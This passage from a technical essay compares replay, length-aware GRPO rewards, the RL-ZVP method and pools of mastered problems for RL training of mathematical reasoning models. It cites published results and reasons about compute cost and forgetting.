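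Replay can take less compute than RL. By the operation counts used earlier, training once on a stored run takes about an eleventh of the compute of an RL group of eight. Replay made about five passes over the stored runs, so each run took just under half the compute of the RL group. Checking the tasks adds to this, because two rounds of four attempts use eight rollouts, as many as one RL group, and a single software run can last up to 160 minutes. If a developer checks every task twice, most of the time saved is lost unless RL would have visited each task several times.

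Replay has one clear advantage on a mastered task, because a stored success always gives SFT something to reinforce. It saves a lot of effort if the developer checks only a sample of mastered tasks and replays successes where the sample shows a decline.

### When a correct answer could be shorter

Developers usually want more than correct answers. In *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs*, Yoshihara, Yamaguchi and Inoue (2025) first ran SFT for ten passes over 7,900 difficult problems to make the model more accurate, which also made its answers longer. They then ran 50 steps of GRPO, mainly to shorten the answers.

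Their reward scores correct answers from 0.1 to 1.0, with longer ones scoring lower. Wrong answers score from -1.0 to -0.1, with short ones scoring lowest. The reward also includes a separate length penalty and a bonus for correct formatting.

Including length in the reward changes which groups are uninformative. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) makes explicit that the share of prompts that can produce a GRPO signal depends on the reward. When length counts, eight correct answers to 17 × 24 almost never all earn the same reward, because they are rarely all the same length.

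The table gives the results for the largest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with accuracy averaged over 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 9,590 | 46.7 | 10,602 | 86.4 | 2,556 |
| RL only | 60.9 | 7,255 | 41.8 | 8,246 | – | – |
| SFT only | 65.2 | 10,268 | 49.7 | 11,264 | 88.1 | 2,969 |
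| SFT, then RL | 66.0 | 7,932 | 49.2 | 9,066 | 91.2 | 2,084 |

RL after SFT shortened the answers by 20 to 30% while accuracy stayed level or rose. The developer benefits from shorter answers every time somebody uses the model, and that benefit can justify rollouts that teach the model nothing about correctness. RL without the extra SFT also shortened the answers, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points on one AIME set and 4.9 on the other.

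The smaller models benefited less. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers became 8 to 10% shorter after RL. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave longer answers than before any of this training, with slightly lower accuracy on AIME 2024.

Yoshihara and colleagues didn't select mastered problems for RL, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from such problems. Mastered problems may still suit this purpose, because when all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of length and format. If some were wrong, correctness would account for most of the difference.

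The same property makes this kind of training risky. Standard GRPO ignores the scale of reward differences, so the pressure to be brief continues at full strength after the model has mastered the problem. A similar pressure to ask fewer questions made Murphy and Saenz's clinical agent perform worse on high-risk patients. Yoshihara and colleagues found no such losses on AIME problems that the original 14B model nearly always solved, but the two AIME sets contain only 60 problems in total. Developers who reward brevity need to keep testing the rare cases where the extra words matter.

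### Rewarding a group with no failures

Another approach keeps the right-or-wrong reward and changes what GRPO does with an all-correct group. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, call their method RL-ZVP. On mixed groups it works exactly like GRPO. When all the rewards are equal, it replaces the zero advantage of the token at position $t$ with

$$A_t = \begin{cases}\alpha\,\mathcal{H}_t & \text{if every answer is correct,}\\[2pt] -\alpha\,\big(\max_k \mathcal{H}_k-\mathcal{H}_t\big) & \text{if every answer is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

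Here $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the model's entropy when it chose the token, the maximum is taken over all tokens in the same answer, and $\alpha$ scales the rewards and penalties. In an all-correct group, the highest-entropy tokens get the largest reward. With $\alpha=0.1$, a token chosen between two equally likely options gets about 0.07, and a token with near-zero entropy gets almost nothing. In an all-wrong group, the highest-entropy tokens get the smallest penalty, so that the model can try those choices again.

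Le and colleagues used RL-ZVP to train two Qwen3 models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks. Average accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with GRPO for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points higher for the 8-billion-parameter model. With the same number of rollouts, RL-ZVP also beat dynamic sampling and GRESO, which discard or skip uninformative groups.

These gains are little evidence about the value of practising mastered problems, because the method also uses all-wrong groups. The 8B model initially solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch, so its early gains can't have come from practising mastered ones. An experiment on the smaller model separates the effects of the two kinds of group on three of the benchmarks.

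| Uninformative groups used | Average accuracy | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 46.8 | 66.4 |
| All-correct only | 47.8 | 66.3 |
| All-wrong only | 47.3 | 66.7 |
| Both | 49.9 | 69.8 |
| Both, without entropy weighting | 46.9 | 66.1 |

Using all-correct groups alone raised accuracy by one point but did not raise pass@8. Adding them to the all-wrong groups seems to help more, by 2.7 points, but about 90% of that gain came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The method is also sensitive to $\alpha$. The average was 46.8 at 0.05, the same as GRPO, and a point lower at 0.3.

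There is a mathematical reason to expect little benefit from all-correct groups. The weight $\alpha\mathcal{H}_t$ depends only on the text before the token. If the model always solves the problem, every token it might choose next gets the same weight, and their effects on the model cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to 1. (Dividing by the length of the answer and reusing rollouts for several updates complicate this a little.) The remaining effect is mostly noise. Each update makes the tokens the model happened to sample more likely, which can narrow the policy without making it more accurate. Entropy did fall during these runs, although Le and colleagues interpret that as growing confidence.

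Another team's test was less encouraging. When *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a GRPO recipe for two small Qwen3.5 models, scores on text, image and video tasks rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The baseline already replayed prompts, which may have left less for RL-ZVP to add.

*EchoRL* also looks for useful signal in all-correct groups by selecting stretches of the successful answers. Other methods try to produce failures. Kim and colleagues restart the model from a wrong opening, and *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the randomness of sampling for each prompt based on the model's record on that prompt. More random sampling should make the model fail mastered problems more often. It may also produce careless mistakes that the model would seldom make in normal use, and training against those wouldn't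 necessarily make the model more reliable.

### A small pool of easy problems

Some developers keep a few mastered problems in RL to stabilise training. In one recipe for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the developers first removed mathematics problems that the model solved more than 90% of the time after SFT. During RL, they used dynamic sampling, which needed more and more rollouts as the model learned to solve some problems every time.

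Dropping perfectly solved problems altogether made the updates unstable in preliminary tests. The developers therefore moved these problems to a separate pool and gave each draw a 10% chance of coming from it. They report that this kept training stable and made sampling more efficient, but they give no measurements that isolate the effect of the pool.

It isn't obvious why the pool should help. The recipe had no penalty for drifting from a reference model, so all-correct groups from the pool could affect training only by taking up space in the batch, which would make each update smaller. If the system filters those groups out, the pool affects training only when the model gets an answer wrong, and it then both detects forgetting and helps correct it. *Learning What to Learn* keeps all-correct problems for a similar reason, also without testing it.

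Dropping solved problems probably doesn't always make training unstable. After much larger experiments, Khatri and colleagues recommend permanently dropping a problem once the model's success rate on it reaches 0.9. Reserving a tenth of the draws for a pool of mastered problems is a reasonable precaution for a developer who sees training become erratic, but this doesn't justify generating a full group of answers for every mastered problem on every pass.

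### Which reasons justify full exploration?

Full groups of rollouts make sense when the reward still differs between correct answers based on something the developer cares about, such as length or clarity. They also make sense for long tasks where the model is reliable at each step, because it hasn't mastered the task as a whole.

The danger of forgetting justifies much less practice than routinely training on every mastered problem. To check a mastered skill, a developer could have the model attempt 100 of its problems four times each. If the success rate had fallen from 0.99 to 0.95, the expected number of failures among the 400 attempts would rise from 4 to 20, which is easy to notice. One ordinary pass over 2,000 mastered problems, with eight rollouts each, would take 16,000 attempts. If the check shows a decline, the developer can replay stored successes or return the affected problems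 to RL, where the model will again fail at some of them and learn from those failures.

RL-ZVP can extract a signal from all-correct groups, and trying it on groups a run has already produced requires no extra rollouts. But there is not yet enough evidence that these groups improve accuracy to justify generating more of them.
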